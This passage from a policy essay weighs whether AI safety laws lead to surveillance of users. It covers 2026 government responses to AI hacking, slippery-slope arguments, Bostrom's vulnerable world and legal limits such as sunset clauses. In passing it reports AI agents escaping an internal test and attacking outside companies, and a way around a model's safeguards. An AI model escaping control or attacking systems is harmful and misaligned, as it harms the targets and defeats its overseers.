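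The framework also does not restrict open models that developers have already released. Developers can restrict a closed model on their own servers, but anyone can run an open model on a private computer, so restricting open models after release would intrude much more on people's lives. The administration avoided that problem for now by leaving them out.

Trump publicly resisted going further. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, Trump conceded that some regulation was necessary but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He worried more about losing the American lead over China. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News)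 quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

This is poor evidence for premise 2, the claim that governments answer disasters with intrusive powers. The president did not seek new powers from Congress even after a summer of AI hacking, at a time when most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. That outcome is closer to the "no law at all" that Salib thought possible. But Trump may have felt little need for a new law, since his administration had just removed a model from the market without one.

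### California and the European Commission

California sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company disclosed the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This resembles an ordinary negligence claim, which a state could bring without an AI-specific law. SB 53 was already in force, but the incident reports filed under it are confidential, so the public may never learn whether one contributed to the case.

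The European Union had stronger legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

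The Act may not cover the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes this kind of testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that developers must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines the term only for AI systems, which are models set up for particular uses, and not for the models themselves.

### Which responses watched people

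| Response | Who had to act | What it could reveal about people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Developers that volunteer | Nothing about ordinary users |
| Export directive, June 12 | Anthropic | Nationality of users and staff, if the company had kept the models running for Americans |
| Terms for lifting the directive, June 30 | Anthropic | Possibly the identity of users who misuse the models |
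| Federal testing framework, August | Developers of closed models that volunteer | Who opens a model during its review |
| European Commission's questions, by mid-October | OpenAI and Anthropic | No information about users that the press has reported |
| California's lawsuit, November 16 | OpenAI | No information about users that the press has reported |

Every response put the burden on companies. None made the public prove their identity, and none is known to have let the police read stored chats without a warrant. The two measures closest to surveillance of users were both part of the June episode, and neither came from an AI law.

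The terms for lifting the directive received much less attention than the ban. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter listed three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The third could resemble the chat-scanning duties that civil libertarians fear, because a company usually detects malicious activity by examining what its users do. In its public version of the terms, Anthropic promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and "misuse patterns" and to share its reports on threats before publication. These reports might contain no names, but the two sides negotiated in private, and outsiders cannot check how much the government learns about individual users.

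A legislature would have had to debate such a duty and define malicious activity. In June the government obtained the promise in under three weeks, while it was blocking the company's most important products.

### Did a law make governments more predictable?

Places with an AI law followed more predictable procedures. Anyone could read in the AI Act which body would investigate, what it could demand and how much it could fine a company. OpenAI can answer California's claims before a judge. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to obey a letter that gave no detailed reasons and was issued under unpublished criteria.

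Europe and California have written procedures that give a company a chance to respond before a decision, but the outcomes are less predictable. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a company's internal tests, and the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale could eventually lead to a longer suspension than the one in June.

The comparison is also imperfect. Europe and California were reacting to a completed attack, which gave them months to gather information, while American officials believed in June that dangerous capabilities were already available to the public. California does not run the country's export controls. And the federal government did have a law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it gave officials wide discretion and was not written for chatbots, so the contrast is between specific laws and a vague one. This resembles Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding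 that repression was more likely to rise after terrorism where a constitution gave the government more discretion.

### Two explanations for the June directive

The government may have sent a private letter because it had no proper procedure for restricting a dangerous model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to issue only one-off private directives. Anthropic had a reason to favor this explanation, because it wants Congress to create a statutory process for blocking unsafe models.

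Within two weeks of the ban on Fable 5, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, and OpenAI agreed. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise concluded that the voluntary order had become a mandatory approval system. If officials were worried about hacking ability in general, a clear law might have given them a better way to act.

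The other explanation is that the administration was hostile to Anthropic and would have found a way to act regardless of the law. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still in court. Weaker models from several companies could perform the task that had alarmed officials, but only Anthropic received a directive. OpenAI also seems to have been treated more leniently later. Its agents attacked a real company in July, yet the accounts of the federal response in August mention no similar order.

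That difference has innocent explanations too. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so an export rule about customers would not have addressed the problem. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that Anthropic also shared responsibility for the government's overreaction, because it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously. His view resembles Frazier's concern that talk of catastrophe makes emergency powers seem normal.

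A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. The lack of a procedure explains why the government acted through an unexplained letter with no clear means of appeal. It is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. Hostility could account for that difference, but so could Fable 5 already being public when GPT-5.6 was not.

The prevention argument is stronger if a missing procedure caused the harsh response, because the right law could then have made it milder, as the second half of premise 3 claims. If hostility caused it, officials might have stretched or ignored that law too. They had already departed from the department's published opinions on remote access, and in 2001 the government bypassed a far more explicit surveillance law.

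Even the first explanation gives only limited support to modest oversight. In June, there was no rule about when the government may take a model off the market. SB 53, by contrast, tells developers what to publish and report. It had been in force for more than five months, and there is no sign that it influenced the Commerce Department. As a state law, it could not have stopped the department anyway. A federal version that only required safety plans and incident reports would not have set the missing rule either.

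### Why scares are a poor guide to a catastrophe

These events don't show how a government would treat the public after an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress refused President Clinton most of the wiretapping powers he wanted. Anyone who used that response to estimate H, the intrusion that follows a disaster, would have badly underestimated what followed September 11.

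Two scares are also a very small sample. Even if half of all such scares led to new surveillance of the public, there would be a one-in-four chance that two independent scares led to none.

The events provide just as little evidence about whether oversight prevents disasters. The Commerce Department acted ten days after the June order, before agencies had written the framework. SB 53 did not stop the agents from attacking Hugging Face, but nobody knows how many incidents would have occurred without it.

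The public record of government reactions may be incomplete. The Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters privately, and the public learned about this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later published the text. A company that received a similar letter about its users' data might comply quietly. The National Security Agency's warrantless interception of calls, for example, stayed secret for four years.

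## Does the argument justify ever-growing controls?

In June 2026 the federal government went from a voluntary review of AI models to a ban on foreign users in ten days. Critics of AI regulation had warned of some such escalation for three years. Their warnings are versions of the no-stopping-point objection, which in full has three parts:

1. No event can count against the prevention argument. Calm shows that oversight works, and an incident shows that the country needs more of it.
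2. As capable models spread and get cheaper, watching a few companies is no longer enough, so the same reasoning reaches users.
3. Early rules create the offices and flows of information that a crackdown would use.

### Whether any event could prove it wrong

Suppose a country passes an AI safety law. If five years pass without an attack, supporters can credit the law, and if an attack happens, they can say the law was too weak. Neither outcome gives them a reason to repeal it.

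Some critics think fear of new technology has usually led to new laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. He would rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, also thinks existing laws are adequate with some changes, and objects to treating AI as one technology when each industry applies it differently. Relying on existing law would set a clear limit on new controls, but courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, so a lawsuit over an attack that killed thousands would come too late to prevent a crackdown.

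The complaint about evidence is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone initially thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of disaster each year, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. If AI is fairly safe, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. If it is dangerous but a modest law cuts the yearly risk to 15%, the chance is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, five quiet years should lower the person's belief that AI is dangerous from 50% to 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.95), or about 32%.

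| What the person thinks the law achieves | Yearly chance of disaster if AI is dangerous | Belief that AI is dangerous after five quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 26% |
| A modest reduction | 15% | 32% |
| Almost complete protection | 2% | 49% |

Years without a catastrophe should always make a reasonable person somewhat less worried. But they barely change the mind of someone who thinks the law gives near-complete protection, and that person could support strict controls forever. The critics are therefore right about sweeping controls whose supporters claim that level of protection. Supporters of safety plans and incident reports can't plausibly claim that much, so they have to accept a long period without a catastrophe as evidence against their case. They can also point to evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster, such as tests of what new models can do.

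The slippery-slope objection can have the same flaw. If a critic treats every new rule as proof that controls will keep growing, and every repeal as a brief pause, no event could refute the objection either.

### When capable models become cheap

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay by a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, explains how rules for a few companies could end in surveillance of home computers. Its target was a July 2023 white paper on frontier models, whose authors included people connected to OpenAI and Google. The paper proposed safety standards and either a supervisor with the power to punish violations or a system of licenses. Howard's reasoning has four steps:

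1. An AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm.
2. A government that insists on a guarantee must keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.
3. Some people will steal a model or train their own, perhaps by linking many home computers over the internet. Gaming computers use the same kind of chip as AI training, and in 2023 they had more total computing power than AI developers did.
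4. To stop them, the government has to monitor home computers.

Howard quotes Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who had studied monitoring features for AI chips. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules completely would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard takes this as an admission that the policy leads to such policing. But Shavit, a supporter of chip monitoring, was also naming a point at which he would stop.

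The second step is weak because few laws guarantee anything. A government that only wants to make a disaster less likely can tolerate some people training models at home, much as it tolerates some unlicensed drivers. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, does not try to stop anyone from training models. Howard also argued that governments had time to wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks far too low now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

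The third step has become harder to dismiss because computing keeps getting cheaper. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) notes that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years and $400,000 in twenty. If a law defines frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, it will gradually extend to small companies and eventually to hobbyists. If it defines them by training cost instead, it will gradually stop covering models as dangerous as those it was written for.

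SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, ran into this problem. Its early text covered models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, and any others that performed as well. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (Ball, 2024), Dean Ball objected that this definition would soon cover startups and open models, even if it covered only the largest companies at the time. The legislature later added a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. This protected startups but also exempted cheaper models that could be just as dangerous.

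Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a worldwide pause in AI development, expecting it to become harder to enforce as hardware became smaller and cheaper. Belrose also feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause would risk permanent tyranny. A law about safety plans doesn't need such an authority, but a government that starts with safety plans and later bans certain models would face the same enforcement problem.

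The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more recent version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restricting the leading companies therefore provides only a few months' delay, unless the government also restricts open models and paid access to closed ones. If supporters of such restrictions cannot name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that demands for government power "will keep escalating as capabilities advance".

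Their alternative is resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses so that misuse does less damage. They recommend helping hospitals and schools with weak computer security, rewarding people who find software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking access to dangerous biological materials. Even this alternative collects some information about people, although far fewer people buy synthetic DNA than use chatbots. They also accept that early access to new models could give defenders more time, and the few months might be worth having if defenders used them well.

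### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which this reasoning does end with surveillance of everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

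The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

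- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, even ones that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group. At one in a million, if 5,000 laboratory workers could use a black-ball technology, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.005, and background checks might be enough. If a billion people could use it, the expected number would be 1,000. Stopping 99% of them would still leave ten, and bringing the expected number below one would require stopping more than 99.9%. So oversight of a few organizations might be enough at first but not after the technology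 spreads.

Bostrom describes the necessary system as a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to a monitoring station. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" does not recommend building a system of ubiquitous surveillance. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says he left most of the disadvantages of surveillance out of the paper. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, so it would not justify a system for enforcing ordinary laws. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories,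 customer checks by biotechnology suppliers and better systems for whistleblowers.

Bostrom comes closest to the prevention argument when he discusses timing. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, though he admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could prevent a more dangerous project from being started in a crisis.

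This is the prevention argument applied to mass surveillance, and it is the critics' best support. Someone could use the same sentence to defend either a published safety plan or a camera around everyone's neck. Bostrom says only that a project undertaken in calm times "might" have this effect, and he offers no historical case in which one did. The American experience after 2001 is not encouraging, since the government bypassed the surveillance court it already had.

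The hypothesis leads to universal surveillance only if the technology is easy to use, enormously destructive and hard to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan dispute that biological weapons are easy to use or hard to defend against, because an attacker who has learned what to do from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If each of those three obstacles independently stopped nine attackers in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past them all. That equals the 99.9% in the earlier example, without anyone reading private chats. The obstacles are not really independent, since a trained biologist might overcome all three, and better AI could replace some of the skill. But the calculation shows that a very low failure rate is possible without surveillance.

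Surveillance of users would also have done little to stop OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face.

### Do early rules build the machinery of a crackdown?

Critics often warn that a mild law is only the beginning. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, warned in 2023 that policymakers were about to replace a hypothetical danger from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing and science. Ball wrote that for two decades American agencies had been stretching existing law "to its breaking point" to gain as much power as they could, and he expected them to do the same with SB 1047.

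The June 2026 directive against Anthropic proved him right about officials' habit of stretching the laws they have. But the law the Commerce Department stretched was an export control statute, so it did not need a modest AI law to reach foreign users.

The voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered on June 2 is a better example of oversight machinery. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the order ruled out mandatory licensing but set up much of the structure that a mandatory system would need. In May, the James Madison Institute complained that the planned review looked "remarkably similar" to the system the administration had abolished 16 months earlier, and was arguably more intrusive. If that is right, abolishing the first system did not prevent the second. The administration rebuilt it "from scratch"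 once Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, alarmed officials.

In September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Governor Newsom's desk, Scott Aaronson responded to the charge that modest AI rules would lead to ever-stricter ones. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that he could find only one reason that made sense to him for so many technology leaders to oppose a bill he considered mild. They must think that once people worried about catastrophe had won any legal recognition, they would "take a mile rather than an inch". He replied that the same argument would defeat any AI regulation.

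Aaronson is right that a slippery slope needs more than a first step. Suppose four further steps separate safety plans from a duty to scan chats: a power to block models, limits on open models, identity checks on users, and finally the scanning. If each step has a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 6%. At 80% a step, it is 41%. If scanning had a 5% chance of being required even without the safety plans, the plans would add only about one percentage point in the first case but 36 in the second. The disagreement is about the chance of each step, which neither side has tried to estimate.

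His reply is weaker against someone who objects to a particular provision. A critic could oppose SB 1047's identity checks for data-center customers without opposing every AI law. Several of the best-known critics accept some regulation. Ball supported reporting requirements for frontier models. Howard wanted developers to disclose how they built their models and thought governments should regulate high-risk uses. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. Most of their objections are to licenses, bans and pauses, so they are closer to accepting modest oversight than the heated debate suggests.

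### The record from 2023 to 2026

If the prevention argument escalated by itself, each round of proposals should have been stricter than the last. The main federal and state steps show something less regular:

| Date | Step | Main reason | Reach beyond developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report large training runs and safety tests | Forecasts of danger | Asks for a rule on identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies |
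| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | He objects that it singles out models by size and cost | Its customer checks for data centers fail too |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | A new administration that opposes such rules | None |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York enact narrower laws | Forecasts of danger, after compromises with industry | No direct duty to collect information about users |
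| January 2026 | The Commerce Department requires identity checks on buyers of AI chips and their customers | Export policy | Mostly companies |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Mythos's hacking ability | Nothing about ordinary users |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block models | Mythos, and forecasts of other dangers | Possible reports about some customers |
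| June 12 to 30, 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models, then relents | A way around one model's safeguards | Foreign users, and in practice everyone, lose access |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in some data centers that serve Chinese companies | Rivalry with China | Large customers of those data centers |
| Early December 2026 | Congress considers stricter chip export controls in the annual defense bill | Rivalry with China | Depends on the final text |

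The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the November rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports on the defense bill.

From autumn 2023 to the end of 2025, the people making the prevention argument mostly lost. Biden's order lasted 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed the rule on cloud customers in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 32 to 1, but Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later imposed fewer duties. New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it was final, but it created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, the kind of institution that critics expect to grow.

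Federal policy then tightened unevenly in 2026. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models but chose a voluntary review. Ten days later it acted more harshly than a licensing law might have, and within three weeks it reversed itself. This looks more like officials improvising than a series of rules that each led to the next.

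Governments have reversed technology controls before. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that initially would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

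Moratoriums have a similarly mixed history. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett) divides them into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and those that became indefinite bans. These cases contradict both the claim that controls always grow and the claim that they always fade.

### New evidence or the same argument?

Anthropic's change of position is the hardest case for supporters of modest oversight, because it gives critics a strong example of a first control leading to a second. In 2025 the company backed laws that required developers to describe their safety practices. By June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to keep a model off the market.

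Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published two days before the Commerce Department's directive. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. He had seen this in Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort. Transparency laws would gather evidence, and legislators could write precise rules later. He thinks Mythos now provides that evidence. According to Anthropic's separate summary of its proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

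The part of Amodei's proposal about cyberattacks rests on new evidence, not just on the argument itself. If Mythos had been no better at hacking than earlier models, he would have had little to base the essay on. But the power to block models would also cover three other risks: biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei says only that the first two "may" soon follow. That part of the proposal still relies on forecasts, as the 2023 order did.

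The evidence on hacking is open to dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that anyone can download many of these tools. Defenders adopted them too and benefited more than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that language models bring real improvements, but doubt that these justify extraordinary measures.

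Anthropic's proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, which would extend controls to models trained with less computing, but the company-size tests would exempt small developers. The government could act only on the four risks, and Amodei wants protection against political favoritism. Anthropic has a stake in the result. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected rivals to accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its lead.

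Kapoor and Narayanan had asked supporters of strong measures where they would draw the line, and whether they would restrict open models, require approval for every release or limit where researchers could move. Amodei's essay answers the question about approval fairly clearly, since every model above the threshold would need testing and the government could block its release. The proposal leaves a serious gap on open models. Amodei says authorities should be able to reverse a dangerous release, but for an open model that would mean finding everyone who had copied it.

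Amodei also allows for a further step, writing that the country may need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like airplanes. He says the transparency laws, among other things, "tee up a fast reaction in the future". Critics who called modest laws a first installment were right about what one of the laws' main supporters had in mind. But they have not shown that the later installments ignore the evidence. Amodei says he does not want to get ahead of the evidence, and Congress had not adopted his proposal as of early December 2026.

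Government agencies can currently buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk, and Amodei's essay asks Congress to end this practice. So a proposal for more control of AI companies can also call for less surveillance of the public. Supporters of the no-stopping-point objection usually assume that the two grow together.

### The steps that reached users

In this record, only the June directive directly cut off members of the public. Several other measures concerned customers of cloud companies, chip sellers and data centers, and those customers are mostly businesses. No law in the table required a developer to identify ordinary users or scan their chats.

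The measures that came closest to users also had little to do with laws like SB 53. They came mainly from export policy, where officials wanted to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The history of those controls is nevertheless the best evidence for the second part of the objection, because it shows a government widening a rule each time people found a way around it:

1. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
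2. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers in other countries.
3. By 2026 American rules had reached the customers of chip buyers, and in November the government began requiring licenses for chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.
4. A company without any of those chips can still copy an American model's abilities through distillation.

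Distillation happens through accounts that look much like anyone else's, so a developer that wants to stop it has to examine what its customers ask. Anthropic's proposal would have developers set up a way to report these attacks to a government agency. The reports could be narrow, since copying a model takes a very large number of questions, and most people would never come under suspicion. But controls on hardware could plausibly lead to monitoring of users in this way, even without a catastrophe.

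The FBI's limited power to demand business records was eight years old when it became the legal basis for bulk collection. Three years is too short a time to rule out a similar path for safety laws, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

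## Legal limits that could keep early oversight modest

Both sides of the debate can accept that whether AI safety laws grow into something harsher will depend partly on how legislators write them. Lawyers have proposed several ways to limit government powers. Some would limit the oversight law itself. Others would limit the powers a government takes after a disaster, which would reduce H, the intrusion that follows, whether or not an AI law already existed.

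### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend such clauses for AI laws because supporters would have to show that a rule works to keep it. They also recommend a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until the agency enforcing it has the expertise to do so, and a mandatory review of whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. They doubt that politicians will write laws this way, since revising a law can look like backtracking.

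Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections of the Patriot Act but later made 14 of them permanent. France did much the same with its emergency powers. A sunset clause therefore guarantees a vote on whether to keep a power, but a frightened or inattentive legislature can still renew it.

Two drafting details could strengthen these limits. An expiry date should cover the information collected under a power as well as the power itself, because a database can remain in use after the law that created it expires. The date also should not force legislators to reopen an AI law just after an attack, when they would be most inclined to expand it. A clause could extend the existing text by six months if a disaster occurred shortly before the deadline.

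### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version of the sunset clause after September 11. Ackerman (2004) accepted that a government may need extraordinary powers after a major attack but wanted each renewal to be harder to win than the last:

1. The president declares an emergency and acts alone for a week or so, until Congress can vote.
2. A simple majority can continue the emergency for two months.
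3. The next two months require 60% of the vote, and the two after that require 70%.
4. Every later renewal requires 80%.

A minority of just over a fifth could therefore end any long emergency. Ackerman's later restatement in Literary Hub, *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War*, rejects the Bush administration's claim that the president could wage an endless war at home without Congress.

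The French votes described earlier suggest that Ackerman's rule would probably end emergencies that have become routine, but would not restrain a legislature in the weeks after an attack. The National Assembly approved the first extension of the 2015 emergency by 551 to 6, or 99%, so a supermajority rule would not have stopped it. The third extension, in May 2016, passed by only 46 to 20, just under 70%. Ackerman's rule would have blocked it, although more supporters might have attended if their votes had been needed. After the attack in Nice two months later, the next extension passed easily.

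South Africa's constitution has a milder version, requiring 60% of the National Assembly to approve a second or later extension of a state of emergency. For Covid-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister renew it each month without a parliamentary vote. It lasted about two years. A strict emergency procedure protects people only if the government cannot get similar powers from another law.

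*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) argues that Ackerman's proposal is self-defeating. One difficulty is that Ackerman's rule would be an ordinary statute, so a simple majority of Congress could repeal it during the emergency with the president's signature. Tribe and Gudridge opposed the plan on different grounds in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. A formal emergency regime could make powers lawful that courts might otherwise have refused to allow.

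Other scholars would accept far-reaching emergency measures only with broad consensus. In Notice & Comment, a regulation blog, they answered critics who called that requirement "arbitrary and amorphous". Ackerman's percentages at least avoid this problem, because votes can be counted.

No major AI bill uses rising majorities. They would suit a power to scan chats or check users' identities after an attack better than a law on safety plans, which is meant to last.

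### Fixed triggers and Anthropic's draft bill

A fixed trigger lets a government use a power only when a defined event or danger occurs. The definition matters because officials can stretch vague words. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, describes how President Trump declared an "emergency" at the southern border although illegal entries were low. He also invoked the Alien Enemies Act by treating migration and drug smuggling as an "invasion". Earlier presidents had used that law only three times, always during a major war.

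Anthropic's draft AI bill tries to avoid this problem with numbers. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document that has an empty findings section, leaves some penalties blank, and never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

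Under the draft, the government could have a model blocked if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July:

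| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks |
| What must the department show? | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Who inspects developers? | Evaluators who must meet standards and hold a license | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
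| What happens to state laws on frontier AI safety? | It overrides them | It overrides them and also bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

The row on the FRONTIER Act's trigger comes from CFO Dive, and most of the comparison comes from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Cimino said the thresholds came directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a developer must plan for, while the draft uses them to define when the government may intervene. A threshold that works for planning may be too high for intervention, especially since the draft adds the word "imminent".

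The numbers are also less precise than they look, because the trigger is a risk of more than 50 casualties, which someone has to estimate before anyone is hurt. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of helping to kill 20,000 people next month. The expected number of deaths is 100, but the attack will almost certainly not happen. The published accounts of the draft give no minimum probability, so a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether this risk meets the trigger.

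Both triggers allow the government to stop a model but not to search users' conversations, which is the most important feature for civil libertarians. Even a badly worded trigger does limited harm to privacy if the power it gives the government applies only to companies.

### Court review

Under the Anthropic draft, only one federal court, in Washington, could suspend a model, and its first order would last 45 days, Rijo reports. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm of a suspension to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

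Cimino said the aim was to let a court act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers, while guarding against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the other side has heard about the case. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take down a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterward.

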